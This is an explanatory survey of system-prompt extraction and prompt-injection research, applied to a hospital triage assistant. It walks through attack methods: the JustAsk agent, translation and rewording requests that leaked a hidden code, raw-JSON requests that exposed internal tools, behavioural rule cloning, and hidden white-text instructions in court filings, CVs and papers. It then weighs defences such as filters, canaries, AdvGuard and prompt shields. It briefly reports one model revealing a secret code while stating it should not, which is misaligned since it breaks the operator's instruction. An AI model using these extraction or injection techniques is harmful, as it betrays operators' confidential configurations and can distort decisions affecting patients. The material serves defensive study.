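Given one set of 30 sequences from the owl-lover and another from the train-lover, this score would put them in the right order 96% of the time. The assistant version, asked directly to classify the sequences, scored 61%, where guessing gives 50%. The method needs access to a base model and can only choose between descriptions the attacker already has. But an attacker who wants to know whether a prompt contains a particular rule already has two descriptions to compare, one with the rule and one without it.

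### The record before 2026

In February 2023, Bing Chat simply repeated its hidden rules and its internal codename, Sydney, in response to a request from Kevin Liu, and Microsoft confirmed that they were genuine (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026, *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*).

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams hid a short code in a system prompt and tried to extract one another's. Defenders could write protective instructions and add two filters for the model's replies, one an ordinary program and the other a language model. The organisers accepted 44 defences that left the chatbot useful for other purposes. Attackers broke all 44 at least once, although only 5,461 of their 137,063 chats (about 4%) succeeded. Persistence helped, with 15% of successful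 chats containing four or more messages from the attacker, compared with about 6% of unsuccessful ones. The best attackers also adapted to each defence, for example by telling the model to ignore decoy codes when they found that defenders had planted them.

Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, tested chatbots that people had built on ChatGPT by adding their own instructions. They sent the same prepared prompts to 14,904 working chatbots drawn from a random 5% of OpenAI's store. The system prompt leaked from 92.20% of them (the paper also gives 92.90%). Anyone can make such a chatbot, and many creators may never have thought about secrecy, so the survey mainly measures leakage from chatbots with little protection. Serpa and colleagues report a lower but still high rate for protected apps. PRSA,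 one of the older methods in the ExtraHerO comparison, extracted the prompts of 52 out of 100 popular apps in the same store despite their safeguards. PRSA also cloned 46% of a sample of prompts on sale at an online shop, using only the one free example output shown for each.

### What counts as success

Under *exact match*, an extraction succeeds only if a particular string appears in the model's output. The result is unambiguous, but a reply that paraphrases every rule counts as a failed extraction.

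*Semantic similarity* gives credit for paraphrase. A program turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and compares the two lists. If **a** and **b** are the embeddings of the original and the extracted prompt, their similarity is

(**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Texts on the same subject score highly even if they differ on the detail that matters. A copy of the hospital's prompt with a fever threshold of 38 instead of 39 would score almost 1. Measures of shared wording can do worse still. In the calendar example from Li and colleagues, one such measure gave the reversed instruction 84% and a correct restatement only 27%.

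The third option is to count the rules the attacker recovered. Researchers can list the rules in the original prompt and check how many the attacker got right, or build a working copy from the extracted prompt and see how often its answers match the real system's. This comes closest to measuring what the hospital cares about, since someone trying to cheat needs the threshold, not its wording. It is also the hardest option to apply, because someone has to know the true rules.

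### JustAsk and its 41 models

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, built an AI agent called JustAsk that extracts system prompts purely by talking to the target. It has 28 kinds of approach, half of them single messages and half longer conversations, and it learns which ones work on each target. Before every attempt it gives each approach *s* the score

r̄ₛ + √2 × √(ln N / nₛ),

where r̄ₛ is the approach's success rate so far, nₛ is the number of times the agent has used it and N is the total number of attempts. It then uses the approach with the highest score. The second term is large for approaches it has hardly tried, which stops it from settling too early on the first one that works.

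Of the 41 commercial models, 33 revealed their hidden prompts after a single request to reflect on their own guidelines. The other eight, mainly from OpenAI's GPT family, did so only after a longer conversation.

The researchers couldn't see the true prompts of most targets, so they measured how consistent the answers were when they repeated the same approach and when they tried different ones. They counted an average semantic similarity of at least 0.70 as success, and all 41 models reached it. The success rate depends heavily on that threshold. It would have been 90% at 0.75, 73% at 0.80 and 46% at 0.85.

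Most of the recoveries counted as successes contained little detail. Only one model, Grok, supplied its actual prompt text (2%). Another 29% were strong paraphrases that included specific rules and priorities. The remaining 68% were weak, giving only the model's identity and general commitments to being helpful, honest and harmless.

Many of the weak recoveries may not have been leaks. Zheng and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that offers hundreds of models through one account. Developers who use models this way normally supply the system prompt themselves, so some of the targets may have had little or no hidden text to disclose. An assistant trained to be helpful and honest will consistently describe itself in those terms, even without a hidden prompt. The paper's worked example of a successful extraction compares two descriptions of roughly this kind, with a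 similarity of 0.891.

Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer. One of these, StepFun's Step3, named three different companies depending on the approach, and still passed with a consistency of 0.770. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that consistency measures agreement rather than accuracy. They attribute the wrong names to training on other companies' outputs, which is plausible, but if so, at least that part of the answer came from the model's training and not from a hidden prompt.

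### Checks against known prompts

The evidence is better where the true prompt is available. JustAsk's version of Grok's prompt had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI has published. Other people had already recovered the prompts of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by taking the distributed software apart. JustAsk's version of one of those prompts scored 0.94 and contained the same ban on changing files. JustAsk also scored 0.872 on Google's Gemini CLI but only 0.671 on OpenAI's Codex CLI, two programming assistants with public source code. Real prompts can therefore be extracted, with varying accuracy. In controlled conversations, consistency had a correlation of 0.94 with true similarity, so consistency may be a fair guide when there is a prompt to find.

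A sophisticated attacker sometimes gained little over a naive one. On Claude Sonnet 4 with a known prompt, an agent that simply asked for the instructions scored 0.80, and the more sophisticated JustAsk scored 0.889 after ten attempts.

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether instructions in a system prompt can protect it from extraction. They gave four models known system prompts in three versions: one without protection, one with a sentence asking the model not to share its configuration, and one with a long list of known extraction attacks and an instruction to refuse them. The figures measure the semantic similarity between the extracted text and the true prompt, so lower figures mean better protection.

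| Model | No protection | "Do not reveal" instruction | List of known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| **Average** | **0.719** | **0.676** | **0.587** |

The simple instruction lowered the average by 6.0%, though on Claude the extracted prompt was slightly closer to the original than with no protection. The list lowered the average by 18.4%. That figure probably overstates how well the defence would work in practice, since the list covered the approaches JustAsk uses and a real defender won't know the attacker's methods so exactly.

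It is harder to say how much an attacker learns at a score of 0.587. The researchers based the "true" prompts on what they had extracted in the first experiment: the model's name and maker, some general principles and a list of things to refuse. A stranger could guess much of that without contacting the model, and the experiment doesn't report what such a guess would score. The list of attacks removed about 60% of what the attacker had gained by asking if the guess would score 0.5, but about 25% if it would score 0.2.

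### Nevan and the random code

Serpa and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their November 2026 study, Nevan, by hiding a random code that no model could produce from its training alone. The code was 16 letters and digits long, with about 5 × 10²⁸ possible values, and the system prompt that contained it ordered the model never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, tried to get each model to disclose the code, and only an exact match counted.

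The researchers took 363 models from a 6 October 2026 snapshot of OpenRouter's catalogue. The agent extracted the code from 296 of them, or 86% of the 346 that could be tested. The other 17 couldn't be tested, for instance because they produced only audio. (The "eight in ten" of the title counts these models too.) In most of the successful cases, a single message was enough. A request to translate the instructions into French worked on 116 models, although the prompt specifically forbade revealing the code through translation. Requests to reword the instructions in simpler English worked on another 67. The agent tried French first and made later attempts only on the remaining models, so the results don't show that French works better than other languages.

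Claude Opus 4.5 appears in both studies, and how well it seems to protect hidden text depends on the measure. It scored 0.874 on JustAsk's consistency test, a clear success for the attacker. In the controlled test without protection, the recovered prompt had a similarity of 0.600 to the true one, which suggests a rather vague recovery. In Nevan, it disclosed the exact code while explaining that the request was a trick and that it shouldn't comply.

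Fifty models did not reveal the code. Half of them were OpenAI's, including the GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models in the catalogue. Another dozen came from Anthropic, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. The paper's overview also marks an older model, Hermes 3 405B, as not revealing the code, but its detailed list records that it did. Newer models generally did better, but GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 revealed the code while the original GPT-5 did not.

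Prompt hiding seems to have made real progress. Once the easier models were gone, the researcher and the agent held roughly 2,700 more conversations and extracted only one more code. But as Serpa and colleagues rightly say, a failed attack shows only that those attempts failed. They used a single agent, running on one fairly cheap model, and it needed the researcher's help to change strategy. A different attacker might use a method that this agent didn't try.

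Exact-match scoring also misses smaller leaks. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro counts as a holdout, but its refusals gave information away. When the researchers asked it to repeat lists of short strings, it repeated all 20 lists unrelated to the code. When they added a three-character piece of the code, it refused 8 times out of 20, sometimes explaining that one item overlapped with confidential information. An attacker might be able to use such refusals to test guesses about a code piece by piece. Gemini 3.8 Flash showed no such pattern.

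More importantly for the hospital, a random code is unusually easy to protect because the model never has to use it and can refuse every request related to it. Triage rules, however, have to affect every score the model gives, so referrers can see their effects even if the model never recites them.

### Rebuilding rules from ordinary use

Hua, Xu and Li (2026), in *Behavioral Skill Reconstruction*, measured how much an attacker can learn from that. They studied *skills*, packages of instructions and data that an agent loads for particular kinds of task. Their attack, SkillClone, sends only requests that the service is meant to handle and never asks about the instructions. It writes a small program that imitates the service's answers, tests both on new cases and revises the program where the answers differ. Their example is an invented service, much like the hospital's, that sorts documents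 into urgent, review and normal by keywords and length.

The researchers scored each copy of the hidden rules by how often it gave the correct answer on cases held back for testing. Across 21 skills running on one model, copies written from the public description alone were right 25% of the time on average. The average rose to 64% after 42 queries and 78% after 82. The successful copies shared only 35% to 59% of their tokens with the hidden text, so they would have failed a test of exact wording. Filters designed to stop disclosure made little difference. They refused 4 of 5,508 queries, and the copies were at least as accurate as before for 18 of the 21 skills. A separate attack called Daydreaming, which Hua and colleagues cite, recovered 86.8% of the capability of seven skills with a median of 32 queries.

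Some rules were much harder to find. SkillClone did no better than a trivial guess on a detector of network attacks because none of its queries fell close enough to the thresholds. When the researchers chose queries near them by hand, accuracy rose to 96–100%. A table with 230 entries stayed mostly hidden because 24 queries reached only three of them. On another skill, the copy stalled at about 60% because the attacker never suspected one of the factors, and it became perfect when the researchers supplied that factor.

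Hua and colleagues tested only skills with definite right answers, not tasks that depend on judgement. A model that scores letters will apply its rules less consistently than a service that looks up prices.

### How long the hospital's secrets will last

A clinic that refers 40 patients a month sends about as many letters in one month as SkillClone needed to reach 64%, and about as many in two months as it needed to reach 78%. The clinic has a harder task because it can write only about the patients it has, and it sees an appointment date instead of a score. That date also depends on which slots are free. But its doctors already know most of what makes a case urgent, and they need only one reliable way of getting their patients seen sooner, not a complete copy of the rules. They can also share what they learn with other clinics.

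No study has measured how long a real triage system's rules stay hidden, so any estimate is a judgement. The hospital should probably assume that a regular referrer who pays attention will know its main rules within a few months. Exact thresholds and rare combinations of symptoms may stay hidden longer, because few letters test them. If referrers could see the urgency score, they might learn the main rules within a few weeks. If anyone could submit invented letters and see the scores, a determined person might learn them in an afternoon.

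Whether the prompt's exact wording stays secret depends largely on whether outsiders can read what the model writes. If they receive only a date and time, the model can't repeat its prompt to them, and the wording could stay private for years unless an employee or the vendor leaks it. If the model writes even a short free-text note in the appointment letter, it could repeat the prompt there. In a public chat window, the hospital should expect the first person who makes a serious attempt to extract the wording. A newer model that held out in Nevan might delay this, but the hospital shouldn't plan on it.

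The wording may therefore outlast the rules, though it is the less valuable of the two.

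## Slowing prompt leakage

An operator hiding a wrapper prompt can check the model's replies before anyone sees them, watch for suspicious patterns in users' questions, or change the prompt so that a copy is harder to get or less useful. Most developers begin by adding a sentence that tells the model not to reveal its instructions. Das, Amini and Wu (2025) found in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that such instructions were effective against attacks they had written by hand, but a similar sentence did little to stop JustAsk. The other measures take more work, and some need access that a hospital renting a commercial model won't have.

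### Searching replies for the prompt

A simple output filter blocks any reply that contains five consecutive words of the prompt. An ordinary program can do this almost instantly, using only the prompt and the reply. Suppose the hospital's prompt says "treat a fever of 39 or more as urgent". The filter blocks a reply that quotes this sentence, but it lets through the paraphrase "patients become urgent once their temperature reaches 39" and a French translation of the original.

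Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, tested a filter of this kind and concluded that it could not prevent extraction in general. Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, ran a public collection of attacks against GPT-4.1-mini, with and without a filter, and had another model judge whether each reply contained at least a paraphrase of the hidden prompt. The filter reduced the attacks' success rate from 59% to 3%, but only to 48% when the same attacks also asked for an answer in another language.

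A fuzzier filter uses embeddings to compare the meaning of the reply with that of the prompt. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) found that this worked much better than filtering incoming questions. But its embedding model was trained mainly on English text, so a French translation of an English prompt looked unrelated to the original. A multilingual model would help, but it would still have to distinguish leaks from honest replies on the same subject. This is difficult when an assistant's prompt and its ordinary replies are both about fevers and wounds.

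A *canary* avoids this problem. It is a random string that the operator puts in the prompt and nowhere else, so a reply that contains it is almost certainly a leak. A canary also survives translation, as the hidden code in the Nevan study did. However, it can't reveal a leak if the reply only summarises the prompt or repeats the half without the canary. An attacker who suspects a filter can also try to evade it by asking for the text with spaces between the characters. Defenders in the SaTML contest could filter for their hidden code in the same way, and none of them kept it secret. A canary is therefore more useful for detecting leaks than for preventing them.

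### Replacing a reply instead of refusing

Refusing to answer when a filter detects a leak can itself reveal the hidden prompt. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this with an assistant whose hidden prompt limited emails to 100 words. The attacker told it to repeat a sentence stating a word limit, and tried different numbers. The assistant repeated the sentence for most numbers but gave no reply near 100, because the filter detected a leak. Each refusal confirmed a guess. Refusals by Xiaomi's model to repeat pieces of its code confirmed guesses in the same way.

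PromptKeeper, the defence that Jiang and colleagues built, replaces the reply instead. It first measures how strongly the reply seems to depend on the prompt. For a reply made of tokens r₁ to rₙ, it calculates M, the average over all the tokens of

log P(rᵢ | prompt, question, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁).

The operator has already collected two sets of such averages, one from replies the model wrote with the prompt and one from replies it wrote without it. PromptKeeper then works out

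(how common M is among replies with the prompt) / (how common M is among replies without it).

If the ratio is below a threshold, the reply goes to the user. Otherwise the model answers the question again under a dummy prompt, which is about as long as the real one but contains only general instructions. In the email example, the assistant now repeats the sentence whatever the number, so the attacker learns nothing from it. Jiang and colleagues set the threshold so that about 5% of leaking replies should still reach the user.

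On Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, extraction attacks produced text whose semantic similarity to the true prompt was 91.0 out of 100. PromptKeeper reduced this to 73.1, almost the same as the 73.2 measured when the model had no prompt. The embedding filter reduced it to 78.7. PromptKeeper was slightly less effective when the attacker asked only innocent questions, such as what the assistant could help with. In that case it reduced similarity from 90.9 to 85.0, compared with 83.0 for a model without a prompt.

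The method needs the probability of every token in the reply, which many commercial services don't disclose. The operator also has to collect the two sets of averages again whenever the prompt changes, which is a lot of work if the application assembles a new prompt for each query. Jiang and colleagues tested it only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, though nothing in the method depends on size.

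The hospital has a more basic reason to avoid PromptKeeper. The dummy prompt contains no triage rules, so whenever the test wrongly flagged a harmless reply as a leak, the model would score the patient again without the hospital's criteria. Because the replacement is supposed to look like any other reply, nobody would notice the mistake unless the hospital logged every substitution and had someone rescore the letter. That risk may be acceptable for a chatbot that drafts emails, but not for triage.

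### An assistant that kept only its system prompt

All these filters look for the text of the prompt, but an application can leak a lot of information without revealing any of that text. El Yadini (2026), in *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*, describes a test in which the security company Quarkslab attacked a client's customer-support assistant. The testers made more than 200 attempts and never obtained the system prompt. The first 129 attempts all asked the assistant about itself, and all failed.

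The testers then switched to asking ordinary customer questions and telling the assistant to answer in raw JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data. The second attempt worked. When asked about an insurance claim, for example, the assistant returned the raw output of the tool that had looked up the claim instead of a sentence about it. By repeating the trick, the testers obtained the names of the internal agents, the tools and the arguments passed to them, the verdicts of the safety classifier, and procedures written for support staff. A small script then collected the internal documents subject by subject.

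El Yadini protects the client by demonstrating the attack on a replica, a fictional health insurer's assistant running on GPT-4.1-mini. The replica shows how the leak works but not how often it would succeed elsewhere. The system prompt told the assistant to refuse questions about itself, but this instruction didn't cover a customer asking about a claim in an unusual format. The application then passed on whatever the model wrote.

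The ExtraHerO tests on agents showed that tool names, which are also part of the wrapper, are valuable to an attacker. An operator who tested only whether the system prompt leaked would have given this assistant a perfect score.

El Yadini concludes that filtering the output is the only reliable fix. That seems right if the filter specifies what may leave the system. A filter that lists forbidden output has to recognise every translation, format and paraphrase of every secret. It is much easier to have the model fill in a fixed form and let the application send the user only one field. If that field must contain a date, the application can reject anything else. This method needs no access to the model's internals and no knowledge of the attack, but it works only where users don't need free text, which rules out most chatbots.

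### Watching the questions

Chatbots have to reply in free text, so their operators may do better to check what users ask. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) presents AdvGuard, a program that reads only the incoming queries. It needs no access to the system prompt, the replies or the model's internals, so it can sit in front of any commercial service.

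Each new query goes first to a classifier, a small language model trained on known extraction attempts. The classifier gives the query a risk score between 0 and 1, and AdvGuard can block the query if the score exceeds 0.8. This catches someone who asks outright for the hidden rules, but it may miss someone who asks about the assistant's guidelines in general, then asks what one of them means, and then asks for its exact wording.

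AdvGuard therefore keeps a graph of each session, in which every query is a point. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one if their similarity, measured with embeddings, exceeds a threshold. Nayan and colleagues set the threshold using 10,000 harmless queries, so AdvGuard seldom links unrelated questions. Someone who keeps rewording one request builds a cluster of linked queries. AdvGuard scores each cluster by adding up the similarities along its links. Once a cluster contains 30 queries, AdvGuard runs a standard statistical test for outliers to check whether its score is unusually high.

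A high score doesn't prove an attack, since a user who has an assistant redraft the same letter 30 times also builds a cluster, so the final stage examines the cluster's shape. Four equally strong links have the same total strength whether they join five queries in a chain or connect four queries to a central one. To capture this difference, AdvGuard builds a new graph in which each link becomes a point, and two points are connected if the original links shared a query. A graph neural network, trained on labelled examples of attacks and ordinary sessions, then classifies the new graph. If it classifies the graph as an attack, AdvGuard refuses all further queries in that session.

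Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard on queries from four published attack methods, mixed with nine times as many harmless ones. It caught between 91.14% and 100% of the attack queries, depending on the mixture, and flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones. Meta's Prompt Guard, which classifies each query separately, caught only about 35% of the queries from LeakAgent, an attack program trained by trial and error. AdvGuard took 33 milliseconds per query on average, which a user wouldn't notice.

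Most of the benefit seems to come from the clusters. In a separate test on real conversations, the classifier alone caught 69% of attack queries, and adding the similarity graph and the outlier test raised this to 100%. The neural network reduced false alarms, for instance from 6.70% to 3.18% on the most varied set of conversations.

In another experiment, two attack programs could revise their queries after seeing the replies and refusals. They recovered an exact copy of the prompt in 73% to 95% of cases without a defence, depending on the program and the model, and in at most 1% with AdvGuard. However, neither program was designed to defeat AdvGuard. An attacker who knew about the clusters could vary the wording more, or ask fewer than 30 related questions. Nayan and colleagues argue that such tactics would make extraction slow and inefficient, which is plausible for a long prompt, but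 they didn't test it. Most of the successful extractions in Nevan also took a single message, which only the classifier could have stopped.

AdvGuard also deliberately excludes attacks by people who spread their queries over several accounts and attacks that arrive inside documents or tool results. The hospital's letters are documents, so AdvGuard as tested doesn't cover them. Adapting it to them would be awkward, because a clinic's letters about forty patients resemble one another for innocent reasons.

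### Changing the prompt itself

Jawad and Brunel propose adding a protective paragraph, which they call a *shield*, to the end of the system prompt. Their method, PSM, searches for the best wording automatically. One language model suggests five shields. A program tries each of them against 50 extraction attacks and a set of ordinary questions, then shows the suggesting model the best shields so far, with their scores, and asks for five better ones. It repeats this for up to ten rounds. If P is the prompt and S the shield, the search tries to

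minimise L(P + S), subject to U(P + S) ≥ 0.9.

L is roughly the largest share of the prompt's wording that any of the 50 attacks recovers. U measures how close the model's answers are to a set of reference answers, relative to how close they were without the shield. The search needs only ordinary paid access to the model, and the finished shield adds only a little length to the prompt at run time.

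Jawad and Brunel then tested the shields on attacks not used in the search. On the collection mentioned earlier, the average success rate fell from 42% to 8% for GPT-5-mini, from 59% to 5% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 27% to 4% for GPT-4o-mini. Asking for other languages hardly changed these results. But the collection contains 59 attacks, so at 8% nearly five still worked on each prompt on average, and an attacker needs only one to succeed. Jawad and Brunel also warn that a shield may not stop kinds of attack missing from the search.

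The shields did no harm to the answers as measured by semantic similarity to answers written by GPT-4o. Shielded answers scored between 99.7% and 114.8% of the original score. However, the score would barely change if "urgent" became "routine" in an otherwise identical reply, so a hospital that added a shield would have to rescore its own test letters to find out whether any patients had moved between urgent and routine.

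An option that needs fewer resources is to have a reasoning model rewrite the confidentiality rule once, before deployment. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi, 2026) tested this against attacks that ask for the instructions in an unusual format, such as a configuration file or Morse code. The tests used 46 system prompts that models had refused to disclose when asked directly. The rewrite replaced a loose statement of confidentiality with numbered rules that forbade partial disclosure and took priority over users' requests.

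The results varied widely between models. When the attacker asked for YAML, a common format for configuration files, leaks from Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 61% to 4%. On GPT-4.1-mini they fell from 96% to 63%, and on the small open model LLaMA-3-8B from 89% to 54%. Sahu and colleagues also report what they call averages for groups of formats, but some of these are higher than the figure for any single format in the group, so the single-format results are safer to compare. They didn't check whether the rewritten prompts worked as well as the originals.

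Other researchers accept that the prompt will leak and try to make the leaked version useless. In *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024) start with random tokens and adjust them until the model responds to sample questions much as it did under the real prompt. The text version of this method hid little. Its replacement for an instruction to use a pirate accent was mostly gibberish but still contained the words "Speak pirate tone".

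Pape and colleagues had more success when they adjusted the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model uses internally in place of tokens. Adjusted embeddings can take values that correspond to no word, so the model has no text to copy. Of 105 extraction queries, between 11 and 27 recovered a nearly exact copy of the ordinary version, depending on the prompt, but none recovered an exact or nearly exact copy of the altered version. The model's answers under the altered prompt were about as similar to its answers under the original as two sets of answers under the original were to each other. An attacker with full access to the model and the altered embeddings could recover only fragments, such as "pirate accent".

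ProxyPrompt also replaces the prompt, using optimised embeddings that become meaningless if someone extracts them. SysVec stores the instructions as vectors inside the model, so they never appear among its input tokens. All three methods require an operator who runs the model, because companies that rent out models don't normally accept embeddings or internal vectors from customers.

Obfuscation can also introduce errors, which matter far more in a triage prompt than in one that sets a style. Most of the prompts that Pape and colleagues tested were about ten tokens long and concerned style. A triage prompt has thresholds and exceptions, and an obfuscated version that matches it on 640 sample questions may differ on a rare combination of symptoms. No doctor could find the error by reading the obfuscated prompt. Even if that prompt works perfectly, an attacker can still infer the rules from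 the scores, just as with the original.

Nayan and colleagues compared several defences against LeakAgent on four small open models. In the table, 1 means the attacker recovered everything. Shared wording measures the overlap between the recovered text and the true prompt.

| Defence | Exact copies | Shared wording | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84–0.95 | 0.93–0.95 | – |
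| Protective instructions before and after the user's message | 0.22–0.93 | 0.68–0.91 | Control of the prompt |
| Output filter | 0.00–0.19 | 0.34–0.66 | Prompt and replies |
| Prompt obfuscation | 0.01–0.04 | 0.25–0.61 | The model's internals |
| PromptKeeper | 0.00–0.01 | 0.14–0.37 | Token probabilities |
| AdvGuard | 0.00–0.01 | 0.14–0.52 | Users' queries |

AdvGuard almost eliminated exact copies of the prompt on all four models, but on Qwen 2.5 the recovered text still had an overlap of 0.52 with the prompt.

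### Two measures for the hospital

The hospital should show outsiders only the final field, and it should put a canary in the prompt.

The first of these means the model writes nothing that a referrer or patient will read. It fills in a form with one of the four urgency labels, an ordinary program picks the next suitable slot, and the appointment letter comes from a fixed template. Staff can still see the model's reasoning. The hospital loses personalised notes in its letters, but the usual ways of getting a model to recite its prompt, in any language or format, no longer deliver the text to an outsider. The change also stops a thief from getting other patients' records copied into an appointment notice.

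An injected letter could still make the label depend on the prompt, but stealing the prompt this way would be very slow. Four labels can convey at most two bits of information per letter. A 900-token wrapper is roughly 3,600 characters of English, and English carries about one bit per character, so the thief would need about 1,800 letters even if every injection worked. A clinic that refers 40 patients a month would take nearly four years to send that many. Referrers can still learn the rules from the appointments, however.

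Because attackers can't read the model's text, the prompt is most likely to leak through an employee, the vendor or a software mistake. The canary is meant to detect these leaks. It adds a few tokens to the prompt and needs a few lines of code to search everything leaving the hospital's systems, including tool calls. The hospital can give a different canary string to each party that holds a copy of the prompt, such as the vendor and any hired testers, so that it can trace a copy posted online to its source. The canary won't catch a paraphrase, but no other measure here can detect a leak with so little effort.

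A shield would add little, because outsiders no longer see the text it protects, and the hospital would have to recheck its triage scores after every revision. If the hospital opens a public chat window, AdvGuard and a shield would both be worth considering, but the hospital should first give the chat window its own wrapper, without any triage rules.

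## Cleaning and marking untrusted text before the model reads it

A hostile letter can manipulate the hospital's model even if the sender has never seen the wrapper prompt. Before the model reads the letter, the hospital can reduce this risk by removing parts of it, rewriting it, or marking it as material to assess rather than instructions to follow.

Suppose a clinic emails a hospital a two-page PDF about a man whose surgical wound has become red and hot. The clinic's doctor asks the hospital to see him this week and warns it not to give him penicillin. Several ordinary programs process the file before the model reads it. Each can remove a class of attack but can also damage a legitimate letter.

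### From a file to visible text

A PDF stores every piece of text with a position, a size and a colour. Programs that extract the text usually ignore the size and colour, so white words on a white page reach the model as ordinary text. A sender can therefore put text in a letter that the hospital's model reads but its staff don't see.

Litigants have hidden instructions to AI systems in court filings. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) describes a plaintiff suing the New York Bariatric Group who used white 3-point type to tell any AI that processed his filing to side with him. The judge called this "serious litigation abuse" and revoked his right to file electronically. It may be the first documented injection aimed at a US court. LawFuel's *Is This Hidden AI Prompt a New Problem for Lawyers?* (2026) places the case in Connecticut. Strange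 white spaces in the text gave him away, according to Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) reports that he responded by hiding more instructions. In Brazil, a court's own AI flagged hidden instructions to scrutinise a filing only superficially, and the lawyers responsible had to pay a $16,000 fine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*.

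Some academics have embedded instructions in research papers to get positive reviews from AI reviewers. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) mention the practice in *PISanitizer*, and in July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding such instructions in 17 preprints. Job applicants use the technique too. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, Akdemir and Levy, who work at the job site Indeed, collected examples from CVs on the site. In every case they identified, the applicant had used very small white type.

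The hospital can close this gap by turning each page into an image and extracting the text with optical character recognition (OCR). This removes most words that are too small or too pale for a person to see, whatever their content. Searching for instructions would have missed most of the hidden passages in the hireEZ CVs, because they contained none.

OCR makes mistakes, especially with handwriting and faint faxes. If it misses a decimal point, a dose of 2.5 mg becomes 25 mg. Deleting text by colour and size avoids these errors, but would also delete a readable white heading on a dark band. It is safer to extract the text both with OCR and directly from the file, then compare the results. Words that appear only in the file's text are probably hidden, and a number that differs between the two is probably an OCR error. In either case, a member of staff can check the page.

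### Characters, metadata and length

The body of an email is already text, so it needs a different check. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters that take up no space and characters from different alphabets that look identical. A sender can use them to hide text from staff or disguise a word so that a filter misses it. *Normalisation* replaces variant characters with a standard form, and the program that does this can also delete invisible characters.

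NFKC, the most thorough standard form of Unicode normalisation, is dangerous in medicine. It turns superscripts into ordinary digits, so a platelet count of 150 × 10⁹ per litre becomes 150 × 109. It also splits the character ½ into three, so "1½ tablets" becomes "11⁄2 tablets". A milder form, NFC, only unifies different encodings of the same character, so it avoids both errors but leaves more disguised characters unchanged. Neither form replaces a Cyrillic letter with the Latin one it resembles. Deleting invisible characters can also do harm, because Persian and several Indian languages need some of them for correct spelling.

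The PDF also contains metadata, such as a title and an author's name, and it may contain comments and descriptions of images. Dropping all this removes any instructions hidden where staff would never look. But it may also remove a comment in which a second doctor corrected a dose, so the hospital should send any letter that contains comments to a person. The email's headers show which clinic sent the letter, and the hospital needs them to limit how many letters one sender can submit. The application can store the headers without showing them to the model.

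A limit on length removes attacks that depend on volume. Akdemir and Levy noticed that three copies of an injected passage worked better than one, though they didn't study this systematically. Long documents also make injections harder to detect, because the hostile part is a smaller share of the text. But a program that cuts off everything after the second page will do most harm to patients with long and complicated histories, whose letters may have a warning about penicillin on page three. The hospital should pass overlong letters to staff instead of shortening them.

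### Replacing the letter with a form

The most drastic step is to extract a few required values and discard the rest of the letter. For the man with the wound, these might be his age, his temperature, the date of his operation and his symptoms, chosen from a fixed list. An instruction to the model would not fit any of these fields, because each accepts only a date, a listed symptom or a number in a set range, such as 30 to 45 for temperature.

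In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) tested this idea in January on agents that call tools. Before each call, their system prompts a language model to specify the data it expects, including their format and limits. An age, for example, should be between 0 and 120. When the tool returns its result, the model extracts only the data that fit this description. Some tasks need a long passage of text, such as the body of an email that the user wants summarised. A second module gives such passages to the model and checks whether it tries to call a tool. If it does, the module prompts the model to remove whatever triggered the call.

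The researchers ran both modules on AgentDojo, the agent test environment that Edelman and colleagues also used. The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack and the success rate of the strongest of three attacks.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, both modules | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, both modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% | 48.5% | 26.5% | 0.5% |
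| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 28.9% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.5% | 45.4% | 29.8% | 0.1% |

Attacks almost stopped, but Qwen3 lost nearly half of its completed tasks. Even under attack, it completed more tasks without the defence (66%) than with it (47%). The second module caused much of this loss, because it often mistook ordinary data for a trigger and deleted it. With extraction alone, and with the whole conversation available for context, Qwen3 completed 72% of its tasks. The average attack success rate was then 0.7%, compared with 10.3% without a defence. (Both averages include a condition with no attack, which makes them look lower.)

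Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't stop a false value in the right format. If an agent looks up a doctor's email address and the result contains the attacker's address, the extraction step passes it on. It would also pass on a false temperature of 39.4.

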